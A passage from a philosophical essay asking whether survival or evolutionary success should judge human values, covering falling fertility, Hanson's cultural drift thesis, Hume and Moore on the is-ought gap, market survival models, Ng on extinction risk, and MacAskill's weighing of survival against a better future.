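Selection also can't keep up with every new way of getting what we need. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, observe that drive-through breakfasts are too recent for us to have evolved a liking for them, but they satisfy hunger, which is ancient. Similarly, people once gained status by clearing fields and may now gain it by learning a programming language, so a general desire for status is more useful than a desire to clear fields.

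These models show why a taste for food or status would have helped our ancestors, but they don't show that any particular taste arose this way. There is a strong case that hunger, pain and sexual desire, which we share with many other animals, did. The case is much weaker for wants that people learn from one another, such as the Shakers' wish to be celibate.

### Falling birth rates

A stand-in, such as a liking for food, works only while the conditions that made it useful last. Suppose someone with plenty of food knows that another meal would reduce their chance of reproducing by 0.05. Their old liking for food, worth 0.1, still outweighs the harm, so they eat.

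Contraception has had a larger effect, because it lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, report that the world's average birth rate fell from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where two adults have fewer than two children on average. Where lifetime fertility has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, think that humanity is probably now having too few children to replace itself, which wars and pandemics never brought about.

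Rayo and Robson see falling fertility alongside rising incomes as striking evidence that people will give up offspring for other things. In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether parents with small families end up with more descendants by investing more in each child, which would weaken this evidence. They traced the descendants of people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and found that small families led to richer and better-educated descendants, but fewer of them.

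What people want seems to have changed, as well as what they can do. In *Falling Fertility*, Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026) find that fewer people now believe women or men need children for a fulfilled life, and that this change contributed more than any other to the fall in how many children people intend to have. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* concludes that short-term changes in income or prices can't explain the decline, and points to a broad change in adults' priorities.

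So what people want no longer matches what helps them reproduce. It has diverged less, if at all, from what helps them survive as individuals, since people live much longer than they did a century ago. Whether humanity's survival is at risk is a separate question.

### Have cultures stopped adapting?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2024 that falling fertility is a symptom of a larger failure. In *Our Big Oops* he compares cultures to species and argues that they stay well adapted only if there are many different ones, the badly adapted ones disappear, and neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too quickly. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed them. Now most people copy a single world elite, cultures rarely die, and the world economy doubles in less than twenty years.

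Hanson thinks business practices still evolve well, because firms can try new methods and the worst firms fail. He worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as what counts as success in life, because activists keep changing them for reasons that have little to do with survival, and selection is too weak to undo the harmful changes. He considers fertility the clearest case, but suspects that mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on education are also results.

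*How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, also by Hanson, discusses a second explanation, that habits that once helped people reproduce now respond to the wrong cues. For example, parents with pensions no longer need children to support them in old age, and people who seek status spend their most fertile years in education. Hanson thinks both explanations are true, and that weak selection makes such habits last about five and a half times as long as they once would have. That figure is little more than a guess, because he got it by asking five AI language models.

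Fertility data don't clearly favour his theory. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick looked for a common factor behind the birth rates of 236 countries since 1950. They found that this factor peaked in 1978 and that separate national trends, 219 of them downward, now drive the decline. If a single world culture were responsible, the common factor would more likely be driving the decline, although countries could be adopting that culture at different speeds. Birth rates have also fallen most steeply in poor and middle-income countries and among less educated women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think none of the usual explanations accounts for this pattern, and they conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

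Hanson expects small, religious, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim to replace the present world culture within a few centuries. Both double in number about every twenty years. Hanson's forecast depends heavily on whether children raised in such groups stay in them. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group that has 4.8 children per couple, and everyone else, including anyone who leaves the group, has 1.5. The table shows the group's share of the population.

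| Generation | All children stay | Half the children leave |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 51% | 5% |

Hanson also predicts that innovation will nearly stop as the population shrinks. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay, casts doubt on this. It quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, who think universities and other institutions have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, has said the model's results are not a forecast. Hanson accepts that machines could also do more of the research.

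*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a more basic difficulty. If badly adapted cultures die and better adapted ones replace them, selection is working as it always has, so it is unclear who this is a problem for. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from the outside, but what he fears losing matters mainly to people inside it. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* he says that human extinction is unlikely, and lists democracy, pacifism, gender equality and open inquiry among the things that may disappear.

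That list shows that Hanson judges values by something other than survival. If survival were his test, he would have to conclude that the Amish have better values than he does. He values open inquiry for other reasons and reasonably wants it to last, but wanting it to last doesn't make survival the test of its worth. A reader of his essay *Abstraction Worsens Drift* makes the related point that most people in 1500 would have been horrified to learn that women would vote and own land, but few of us think the world would be better if their culture had never changed.

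### Does lasting make something good?

The philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, tried to base ethics on evolution. He thought more highly evolved conduct is better, and that the most highly evolved conduct preserves a person's own life, their children's lives and the lives of others. But he also held that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. So his final standard was pleasure, and he relied on evolution to make people enjoy what keeps them alive.

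The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected this kind of ethics in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, and that moral progress consists in resisting the struggle for existence instead of imitating it. Huxley's examples show that some successful behaviour is wicked. Spencer could have answered that theft fails in the long run, since a society of thieves would collapse. But a few thieves can do well in an honest society for as long as that society lasts, as the yeast cheats did among the producers.

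David Hume pointed out the gap in such arguments in 1740, when he complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The fact that a want helps people survive doesn't imply that anyone ought to have it. To reach that conclusion, we would have to assume that people ought to want whatever helps them survive, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

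Defining "good" as "helps survival" would close the gap, but the two expressions don't mean the same thing. The philosopher G. E. Moore devised a test for such definitions in 1903. It makes no sense to wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried, because that is what the word means, but we can sensibly wonder whether something that helps survival is good. Goodness might still turn out to be survival, just as water turned out to be H₂O even though people could once sensibly wonder whether it was. But chemists identified water with H₂O because this explained how water behaves. A defender of survival would need some comparable success, such as explaining why cruelty is bad even when it helps a group to last.

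Heylighen and two colleagues try to avoid the fallacy in *Evolutionary Values* (Principia Cybernetica Web). They accept that we can't derive our basic values from nature, but argue that these values must be consistent with natural selection, and so adopt survival as the primary value. That requirement is too weak to support their conclusion. Our meals also have to be consistent with staying alive, but that rules out only a few dishes and doesn't make survival the only reason to eat. Similarly, many different sets of values would allow a society to last.

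Heylighen and his colleagues also think that fitness and happiness largely coincide, because happiness is a sign that we are meeting our evolved needs. They think the two differ mainly in timing. If we could make everyone perfectly happy now with opioids but couldn't sustain it, they would choose long-term survival. But this example doesn't separate the two standards, because a utilitarian who counts future happiness would make the same choice.

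Happiness may also fail to measure fitness at all. Robson and Samuelson assume that feelings have limited strength, and that people often choose wrongly between options that feel almost equally good. Selection then favours feelings that respond most sharply to the outcomes a person is likely to face next. When someone's circumstances improve, the range of outcomes they respond to most sharply moves up, and the improvement stops making them feel better. Selection would also keep them from foreseeing this, since otherwise they might not try to improve their circumstances. Robson and Samuelson use the model to explain why people expect to be much happier in California, although those who live there are no happier than anyone else. If they are right, two people with very different fitness may be equally happy.

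Even if our wants are a stand-in for fitness, it doesn't follow that we should follow fitness when the two diverge, as the third premise claims. When a school's test scores rise but its pupils learn less, we should judge the school by the learning, because the people who set the test cared about learning and used scores to measure it. Nobody gave us our wants in order to increase our fitness. Economists who write about Nature designing a utility function are using a metaphor, as Robson and Samuelson make clear. Selection explains why parents love their children, but learning this gives parents no reason to care about copies of their genes instead.

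### Evolution as a reason for doubt

An evolutionary explanation can even make a value look less trustworthy. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street put a dilemma to moral realists, who think some things are right or wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced people's moral beliefs. For example, people who thought parents should kill their children would have left few descendants. If this influence had nothing to do with the moral facts, it would have led us to true beliefs only by an extraordinary coincidence. Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral facts, but it is simpler to suppose that caring for children helped people leave descendants, whether or not it was right.

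Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of the people who hold them. Her argument undermines confidence in moral realism, but it doesn't show that fitness is good. If she is right, how much survival matters to someone depends on how much they value it. If there are instead independent moral facts, the belief that survival is good should be one of the first we question, because selection would have favoured it even if it were false.

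Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to use the dilemma to support utilitarianism. Selection can explain why we put our own families first, but it can hardly explain the belief that everyone's wellbeing matters equally, since people who act on that belief sometimes sacrifice themselves for strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we reach this belief by reasoning, as we reach mathematical beliefs, and can therefore trust it more than our other moral beliefs.

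The philosopher Guy Kahane replied that selection also explains why we think that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If we discard every belief that selection can explain, we keep the principle that everyone's wellbeing matters equally but lose the usual account of what wellbeing is. We would be left with views such as that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation, and the Shakers' admiration for celibacy would become more credible than their neighbours' love of family life. This is a good reason not to reject a value only because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, though it doesn't give us a reason to accept a value on that ground.

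### A future without joy

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a case that directly tests survival as a judge of what people want. He imagines that people can run copies of human minds on computers. Minds that give up play, art and love in order to work would earn more and make more copies of themselves. They might also hand over more and more of their thinking to modules that are not conscious, because these do the job more cheaply. The result might be a huge and growing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

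Suppose we could choose between a billion years of this civilisation and a million years in which ten billion people live happily. If we judge by survival, we should choose the first. Hardly anyone would, and most people would think the first future almost worthless.

The civilisation in the first future survives in the same sense that bacteria do, because it reproduces, adapts and lasts. A defender of survival could object that nobody in it has survived, but to exclude it they would have to say that survival matters only for conscious beings, or only for beings whose lives are worth living. They would then be using consciousness or wellbeing, rather than survival, to judge which kinds of survival are worth having.

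### Survival of what, for how long, and where?

Kloumann and Tygert think that even people who accept survival as the judge can learn the result only afterwards. They argue that if "the fittest" means whatever survives, then "survival of the fittest" is true by definition and can't guide anyone in advance.

Biologists can avoid the circularity by defining fitness as the expected number of offspring. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the other survives but was not fitter. With this definition, we can compare fitness before we know who survives. But we have to decide what to count, over what period, and in which surroundings, and different decisions lead to different answers.

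The fertile religious group in the table illustrates the first of these choices. When half of its children leave, its members make up only 5% of the population after four generations. But many other people descend from those who left, so the founders account for about 18% of everyone's ancestry. The group's genes have done much better than its way of life. In *Four Culture Fixes*, Hanson suggests measuring how much influence today's groups will have in a century or two, through both DNA and culture. To compare two groups on this measure, we would need to know how much culture is worth a given amount of DNA, which we can't learn from survival.

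Heylighen and his colleagues face the same choice. They say that selection has favoured the fitness of genes, which often makes people greedy or aggressive, and they want people to cooperate for the survival of humanity as a whole. Their preference is attractive, but genes can also survive for a very long time, so choosing humanity over genes requires some criterion other than survival.

The period over which survival is judged matters because success in the short run can lead to failure later. In Brennan and Lo's example, creatures that always chose the action suited to sun usually did best for one generation but almost always died out within ten. Judging survival after one generation may therefore favour the opposite behaviour from judging it after ten. *The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) suggests that something similar is happening in modern societies, where competition rewards people and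 organisations that are good at hitting simple targets and gradually removes the variety that a society needs in order to adapt later. The article is a general perspective and does not test this claim, but the weather example shows that the danger is possible in principle.

Fitness also depends on the surroundings. Huxley observed that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. People's surroundings include other people, so a trait that succeeds in one society may fail in another. So we can't say which wants would survive without specifying the world they would have to survive in, and that world depends partly on what we want.

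People who want to steer culture by evolutionary success disagree about where to steer it. *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, a review by Hanson, compares several of them. The psychologist Raymond Cattell wanted eugenics and opposed a world government. The biologist David Sloan Wilson wants a world government that maximises everyone's welfare, but Hanson complains that Wilson doesn't explain how this fits with maximising adaptation. Hanson would rely on markets, which Wilson distrusts.

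### Which traders survive?

We can give a more exact answer for financial markets, where we can say a trader survives if their share of total consumption doesn't shrink to nothing. Many economists used to assume that markets eliminate foolish traders. In 2006 Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this is true.

They first considered complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. Suppose that total output stays within fixed limits. Each trader then has a survival score,

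score = β × e^(−D),

where β is the weight the trader gives to next year's utility relative to this year's, and D measures how far their beliefs are from the truth. If a coin lands heads with probability p and the trader believes that the probability is q, then

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is zero when the beliefs are correct. Any trader whose score is below the highest eventually loses everything. The table shows three traders who bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

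| Trader | β | Believed chance of heads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and correct | 0.98 | 60% | 0.980 |
| Patient and mistaken | 0.98 | 50% | 0.960 |
| Impatient and correct | 0.95 | 60% | 0.950 |

The patient trader with correct beliefs ends up with everything. Without that trader, the patient but mistaken one would drive out the impatient one, even though the impatient one's beliefs are correct. It would be odd to conclude that the impatient trader was wrong to enjoy spending money early in life.

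Attitudes to risk don't appear in the score. They affect how fast losing traders' shares shrink but not which traders keep a share, so bold and cautious traders can survive together if they are equally patient and equally accurate. The score also doesn't depend on whether traders buy prayer books or champagne. Survival here definitely ranks traders by patience and accuracy, but it leaves open almost everything else that people want.

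Blume and Easley showed that when markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and traders with false beliefs can drive out traders with true ones. For example, if people can save only by buying one asset, someone who overestimates its return may save more than someone who estimates it correctly, and end up richer. The wants and beliefs that survive therefore depend on which contracts people can sign. In the populations that Heller and Nehama studied, attitudes to risk mattered a great deal, and a mixture of attitudes did best.

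### Could competition leave only one utility function?

In 2020, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström concluded that fierce enough competition might lead advanced AI systems to adopt nearly the same utility function, which seems to favour the idea of a single function. They considered systems that can rewrite their own utility functions and partly observe one another's. What such an agent wants affects how others treat it. Others will trust an agent that values keeping promises as an end in itself, and they will not blackmail one that would rather suffer any loss than pay. Each agent therefore has a reason to adopt whatever preferences will improve its bargaining position.

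In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson similarly predicts that, if evolution continues for long enough, our descendants will know that they value having many descendants and will treat everything else as a means to that end. A single abstract aim would guide them better in changing surroundings than our mix of habits and desires would. This fits well with Samuelson and Swinkels's model, in which appetites are useful only because animals misjudge the effects of what they do. Descendants who understood those effects perfectly would leave more offspring if offspring were all they wanted.

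Both predictions need strong assumptions. Miller and his colleagues assume that agents can see one another's wants and change their own, which people can do only to a small extent. Even then, competition may preserve differences. If most agents are committed to never backing down, disputes become very harmful, and an agent that sometimes backs down may do better. Hanson assumes that selection continues without interruption. He says a strong world government could stop it, though he thinks a civilisation under one might slowly decay. He also allows that there may be more than one stable outcome.

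If either prediction came true, every agent would have the same utility function, but that function's success would not show that everyone ought to have it. Bostrom's civilisation might also have a shared utility function.

### A reason to care what lasts

The first two premises are true of many of our basic wants, at least as far as reproduction is concerned. The third is false, because a want can help people survive without being good. The fourth holds only after we have decided what should survive, for how long and in what surroundings. We can't make those decisions by appealing to survival.

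A weaker claim, which needs neither of the last two premises, is that if you want something to be true in the far future, you have a reason to care about whatever must survive to make it true. This avoids Hume's objection because the reason comes from something you already want. Hanson applies the claim to descendants when he warns that badly adapted lineages "go away", so anyone who hopes to achieve something through their distant descendants should want those descendants to exist. Similarly, someone who wants democracy to exist in 300 years should worry if democrats have few children and other people's children don't become democrats.

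How much force the claim has depends on the person's aims. It gives little reason for concern to a Shaker who wanted above all to live a holy life, because that aim can be achieved within a lifetime. The claim also doesn't always give people a reason to have children. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that people who fear for the future of truth-seeking could found something like monasteries. Medieval monks preserved books for centuries despite being celibate, but only because other people kept having children, some of whom became monks.

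## How much weight survival deserves against other goods

Someone can reject survival as the test of value and still care about it a great deal, because most good things require somebody alive to enjoy them. The dispute is then about how much we should give up for a better chance of survival. Suppose a government must choose between two policies. The first gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving, with a welfare of 1 if it does. The second gives it a 98% chance, with a welfare of 1.02. If humanity dies out, welfare is 0.

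How much weight survival deserves depends on the role it plays. As a means, it matters only to people whose aims need it, such as anyone who wants democracy to last. If the aim is expected welfare, we multiply the chance of surviving by the welfare of the survivors. The first policy then scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the second scores 0.98 × 1.02 = 0.9996, so the second is better. If survival is instead a constraint that comes before everything else, the first policy is better whatever other benefits the second offers.

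Humanity's existence could also be good in itself, apart from anyone's welfare. If it is worth k, the safer policy scores 0.99(1 + k) and the other scores 0.98(1.02 + k), so the safer one is better only if k is above 0.96. To choose it for this reason, we would have to think humanity's existence alone is worth nearly as much as all the welfare in its future.

### Very cautious or extremely cautious?

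Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, asked how careful we should be about measures that bring benefits but might destroy us, such as nuclear power and genetic engineering. A very cautious planner demands a large benefit for a small risk of extinction, while an extremely cautious one refuses any increase in that risk unless the benefit is infinite.

Extreme caution makes sense if expected future welfare is infinite, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it then seems to be an infinite expected loss. But 98% of infinity is as large as 99% of it, so a policy with a 98% chance of survival has the same expected welfare as one with a 99% chance. To rank them, we have to compare their running totals over time. If welfare is about the same every year, the safer policy's lead in expected total welfare grows every year without limit.

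Infinite welfare also produces a paradox. Most people care about future generations, but less than they care about themselves. Suppose people alive today would give up one unit of their own welfare only if future people gained at least 100. An infinite loss divided by 100 is still infinite, so despite their bias towards themselves, they must refuse every risk of extinction, just as perfectly unselfish people would.

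People today could try to express their bias toward themselves by accepting, for example, a 0.1% chance of ending the future in return for 50 units of welfare. But then they would impose an infinite expected loss on future people to gain 50 units, while in other decisions they would still give up one unit of their own to provide 100. Ng points out that everyone could be better off if people today demanded more than 50 units before taking the risk and made up for it by giving less to the future when no risk is involved. As long as the welfare they demand for the risk and the benefit they require per unit given up are both finite, a further adjustment of this kind would be an improvement.

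Ng avoids this problem by arguing that expected welfare is finite. If total welfare starts at W and grows at a rate i, and the risk of extinction is r a year, expected welfare is W/(r − i) when r is larger than i, and infinite otherwise. Ng put the risk at perhaps 0.01% a year, when the world's population was growing by more than 1%. But no population can keep growing at 1% a year forever. After 20,000 years it would be about 10⁸⁶ times as large, and human bodies would need more matter than there is within 20,000 light years. Even if people spread at the speed of light, doubling the travel time would give them only eight times as much matter, and growth that slow leaves expected welfare finite if the yearly risk is constant. Making people happier has a similar limit, since beyond some point more happiness would require bigger brains.

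If the risk of extinction is 0.01% a year and welfare stays constant, the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare. A measure that adds a 0.1% chance of immediate extinction must therefore bring benefits worth at least ten years of everyone's welfare. This standard is very cautious, but some measures could meet it.

Ng assumes the risk is constant because we know so little about when humanity will be most vulnerable. This assumption is the weak point because, as with extinction discounting, the total becomes infinite again if the risk falls quickly enough. A closed universe would eventually run down, which would rule out an endless future, but Ng accepts that nobody knows whether ours is closed, so the paradox could return.

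### What absolute priority would forbid

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave survival priority without relying on infinite welfare. According to *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, he held that we must never gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". He thought technology had increased our power to change the world faster than our ability to predict the results. He also denied that ordinary human life is so bad that we must improve it whatever the consequences.

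If such a rule applies to every increase in risk, it forbids almost everything. Air travel helps new diseases spread, so it probably raises the risk of extinction, and we would have to ban it even if the increase were one in a trillion. We couldn't fund a hospital while the money could go to another telescope that might find another dangerous asteroid. Other goods would matter only when options were equally safe, which hardly ever happens. Ng thinks that nobody has preferences like this. A starving labourer may refuse to exchange a bowl of rice for any number of trinkets, but would surely give up a tiny fraction of one grain for them.

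Another problem with Jonas's rule is that it protects both humanity's existence and its essence, which could conflict. If only a brutal and permanent dictatorship could prevent extinction, he would have to sacrifice one to protect the other.

A threshold is more moderate. The government could reject any policy that gives humanity less than a 98% chance of surviving, and choose the one with the highest welfare from the rest. Both of our policies pass, so it would choose the second. But it would also have to prefer a 98% chance of a welfare of 0.5 to a 97.99% chance of a welfare of 10, although the difference in risk is unimportant. If it applied the threshold to one decision at a time, it could take a 2% risk fifty times, which would leave humanity with a 36% chance of surviving them all. The limit should therefore cover the total risk over some period, and the length of that period is arbitrary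 too. Officials who can't estimate expected welfare may still find a threshold useful, but that doesn't show that survival has a special kind of value.

### Is humanity worth preserving for its own sake?

If humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and too early. Mogensen suggests in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the main difference from extinction is that others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because there could be so many more flourishing lives. Others think we should conserve humanity because it is a valuable thing that already exists.

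Johann Frick defended the second view in 2017. He argued that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art may be. People who love a cathedral want it to stay standing without necessarily wanting more cathedrals. Similarly, Frick can oppose extinction without wanting as many people as possible.

It is less clear what Frick wants to preserve. *'Humanity'*, a paper that discusses his view, observes that people seem to use the word for something like a corporate body, separate from the human beings who make it up, and that they often define it to include their reasons for valuing it. If humanity includes love and art, Bostrom's joyless workers don't preserve it, but much of its value may lie in the love and art. If humanity is only a biological species, it is hard to see why its survival alone should be worth as much as 0.96 in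 our example.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts from what people already care about. He asks how you would react if you learned that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He expects that few people would be indifferent, which suggests that we care about more than our own experiences. He also doubts that many would judge the news by adding up the joy and suffering that the asteroid would prevent. He thinks most would be dismayed, because valuing something usually involves wanting it to last.

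Many activities would also seem pointless if we knew that humanity would soon disappear. A cancer researcher might give up because a cure could take longer than the time left, and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* concludes from this that humanity's survival matters more to us, in one specific sense, than our own. We can value things while knowing that we will die, but we would find it much harder knowing that humanity was about to disappear.

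Scheffler admits that these are guesses about how people would react. Friendship and music might keep more of their appeal than medical research, and they might be enough for a good life, even if people still regretted that nobody would come after them. The timing of the end also matters, because we already know that humanity will end some day, and this doesn't usually make cancer researchers give up their work. The example is therefore a better reason to want several more centuries than to want another million years. It also supports survival mainly as a condition for other things we value, although Scheffler thinks that survival matters to us in its own right too.

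Other philosophers deny that the absence of future people is a loss to anyone. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that whether causing extinction is wrong depends on the objections people could reasonably make, and that people who never exist have none. On this view, extinction can be wrong because it kills existing people or makes them suffer, but not because it prevents new lives. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes equivalence views like this one, which judge extinction entirely by how it comes about, from further-loss views, which also count what would have come later. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity ended.

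On an equivalence view, there is nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely and happily chooses celibacy. Many people will find that hard to accept, but Scheffler's argument makes the view less extreme than it looks, because the last generation could object to extinction on their own behalf if they would lose much of what made their lives worthwhile.

The philosopher Toby Handfield agrees that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons may also favour survival for a time, but will probably count against it in the end. For instance, if the last habitable places became so harsh that most new lives were miserable, people might have to choose between their own projects and a duty to let the species die out.

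### Surviving or flourishing

Bostrom advises anyone who wants to do good impartially to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such catastrophes include extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a totalitarian state that nobody can overthrow. Survival alone is therefore not enough for an outcome to be OK. But his rule ignores differences between OK outcomes, so following it can lead to bad choices.

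*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction by terrorists from 1% to zero. The government would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5%. Creating it would reduce the future's expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, but Bostrom's rule would still recommend it.

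The rule would work well if every likely future were either nearly worthless or close to some very high value. Bostrom suggests that this may be roughly true, because a good enough civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might never find out what is good, or might not care. Rival groups could also divide up the future and use their shares very differently, making many intermediate outcomes possible. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* objects that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, which can't be true or false. That is fair, but we still shouldn't rely on a rule of thumb in a case like the world government, where we can see that it gives the wrong answer.

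In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) instead multiplies the chance that we avoid a nearly worthless future this century (S) by the value of the future if we do, as a share of the value of the best feasible future (F). He illustrates this with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own estimates.

| Change | S | F | S × F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
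| Make survival certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Make the future as good as possible | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Make the future slightly better | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Raising the future's value from 10% of the best possible to 100% would do 36 times as much good as making survival certain. Raising it to only 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

### How far the comparison depends on its assumptions

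The ratio between the two large gains is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S). It is 1 when S and F are equal, and otherwise the larger gain comes from raising whichever is further from its maximum. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives estimates that produce ratios from 1.9, when S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, to 9,801, when S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the estimates of S and F.

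F is low partly because the standard is high. Forethought sets 100% at a future so good that we should expect only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one. A world of 100 billion happy people without war or poverty could still get a very low score. Someone who thinks such a world has most of the possible value might set F at 0.9. Making survival certain would then add 0.18, while perfecting the future would add only 0.08.

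Forethought objects to this more modest standard. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so there may be no limit on how bad the future could be. If there is a low limit on how good it could be, even a tiny chance of an enormous hell would make humanity's survival bad on balance. This is a serious problem for people who limit only how good the future could be, but it also affects MacAskill's formula, in which raising S is better only if F is positive.

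The formula also needs a definition of "nearly worthless". Forethought counts a future as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where extinction is zero and the best feasible future is 100%. So preventing a future worth 0.09% counts as work on survival, while preventing one worth 0.11% counts as work on value. This cutoff is as arbitrary as the government's 98%, but less harmful, because it affects how we label the work more than which futures we prefer.

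Treating S and F as separate can be misleading, since a badly run world is probably more dangerous and less worth saving. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. F still averages 10% and the risk still averages 20%. But making survival certain adds only about 0.004 instead of 0.02, because most of the catastrophes we prevent are in the badly run world, where F is only 1%.

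In practice, nobody can perfect either quantity, so the choice depends on how much the same effort would improve each. With MacAskill's numbers, one more percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as one more point of S, so work on survival is better if it would raise S by more than eight times as much as the same effort would raise F. Protective equipment and bunkers can reduce the danger from pandemics without everyone's agreement, whereas better global institutions usually need many governments to cooperate. Forethought guesses that work on the future's value is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two differences roughly cancel out. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two kinds of work have similar priority, and such rough guesses can't support a stronger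 conclusion.

How much weight survival deserves also depends on how long other improvements last. If the effects of good laws and values fade over the centuries, ensuring survival may be the only way to change the distant future. Forethought thinks that some institutions could become permanent this century, for instance if advanced AI systems enforced a constitution and made exact copies of themselves to keep enforcing it. Choosing good institutions would then matter much more, but mistakes would also be much harder to correct.

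We can't estimate F without a view about what makes a future good. One person may give a high score to a world of devout villages, and another to a world of scientists who have given up religion. MacAskill thinks we know almost nothing about what the best futures would be like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a society with little risk of catastrophe, where many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection. But people confident in their own vision may not want to keep other futures open.

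## Choosing one value system when people disagree

Even a society that keeps many futures open, as MacAskill recommends, has to make decisions now. Suppose a trustee must decide what to do with an uninhabited island. She has 60% credence (degree of belief) in the view that only human welfare matters, and 40% in the view that wild nature matters most. The table shows how her options score on each view, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same scores in an abstract example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019).

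| Option | Human view (60%) | Nature view (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Farm the whole island | 1 | 0 |
| Farm part of it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Leave it wild | 0 | 1 |

The same numbers and arithmetic could apply to a community in which 60% of people hold the human view, but the 60% would then be a share of people rather than a credence. A credence should depend on the arguments, whereas people usually get one vote each, however good their reasons are.

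### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule is to act on the theory with the highest credence, so the trustee farms the whole island. But this answer depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she realises that the human view has two versions that agree about the island, and she gives each 30% credence. The nature view then has the highest credence, so she must leave the island wild, although nothing relevant has changed. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use a similar case to argue against the rule.

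Two of its defenders, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, reply that versions count as one theory if we are certain they will never differ on what to do. But most versions of a theory differ on some choices. Someone might have 2% credence in one theory and 1% in each of 98 versions of its rival. Under the rule, they would have to follow the first theory even when what it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions.

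She could instead choose the option most likely to be right. This brings her back to farming the whole island, however many versions she distinguishes. But neither rule can lead her to farm part of it, because neither view ranks that option first. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Susan, who can give a drug to a person or to a chimpanzee, or split it between them, and doesn't know whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the drug seems the sensible choice because it is certain to be slightly wrong, while each of the other options has an even chance of being extremely wrong.

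### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend considering both our credence in each theory and how much is at stake according to it. Each theory gives every option a degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each option, we multiply the choiceworthiness under each theory by our credence in that theory and add up the results. We then choose the option with the highest total.

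If the scores for the island are in the same unit, farming all of it gets 0.6, farming part gets 0.7 and leaving it wild gets 0.4. But if the choice between farm and wilderness matters k times as much on the nature view as on the other view, the totals are 0.6, 0.42 + 0.28k and 0.4k. The trustee should then farm the whole island if k is below about 0.64, farm part of it if k is between 0.64 and 3.5, and leave it wild if k is above 3.5. This method requires her to compare the stakes across theories, perhaps with one of the scaling rules that we tried on Ann and Ben.

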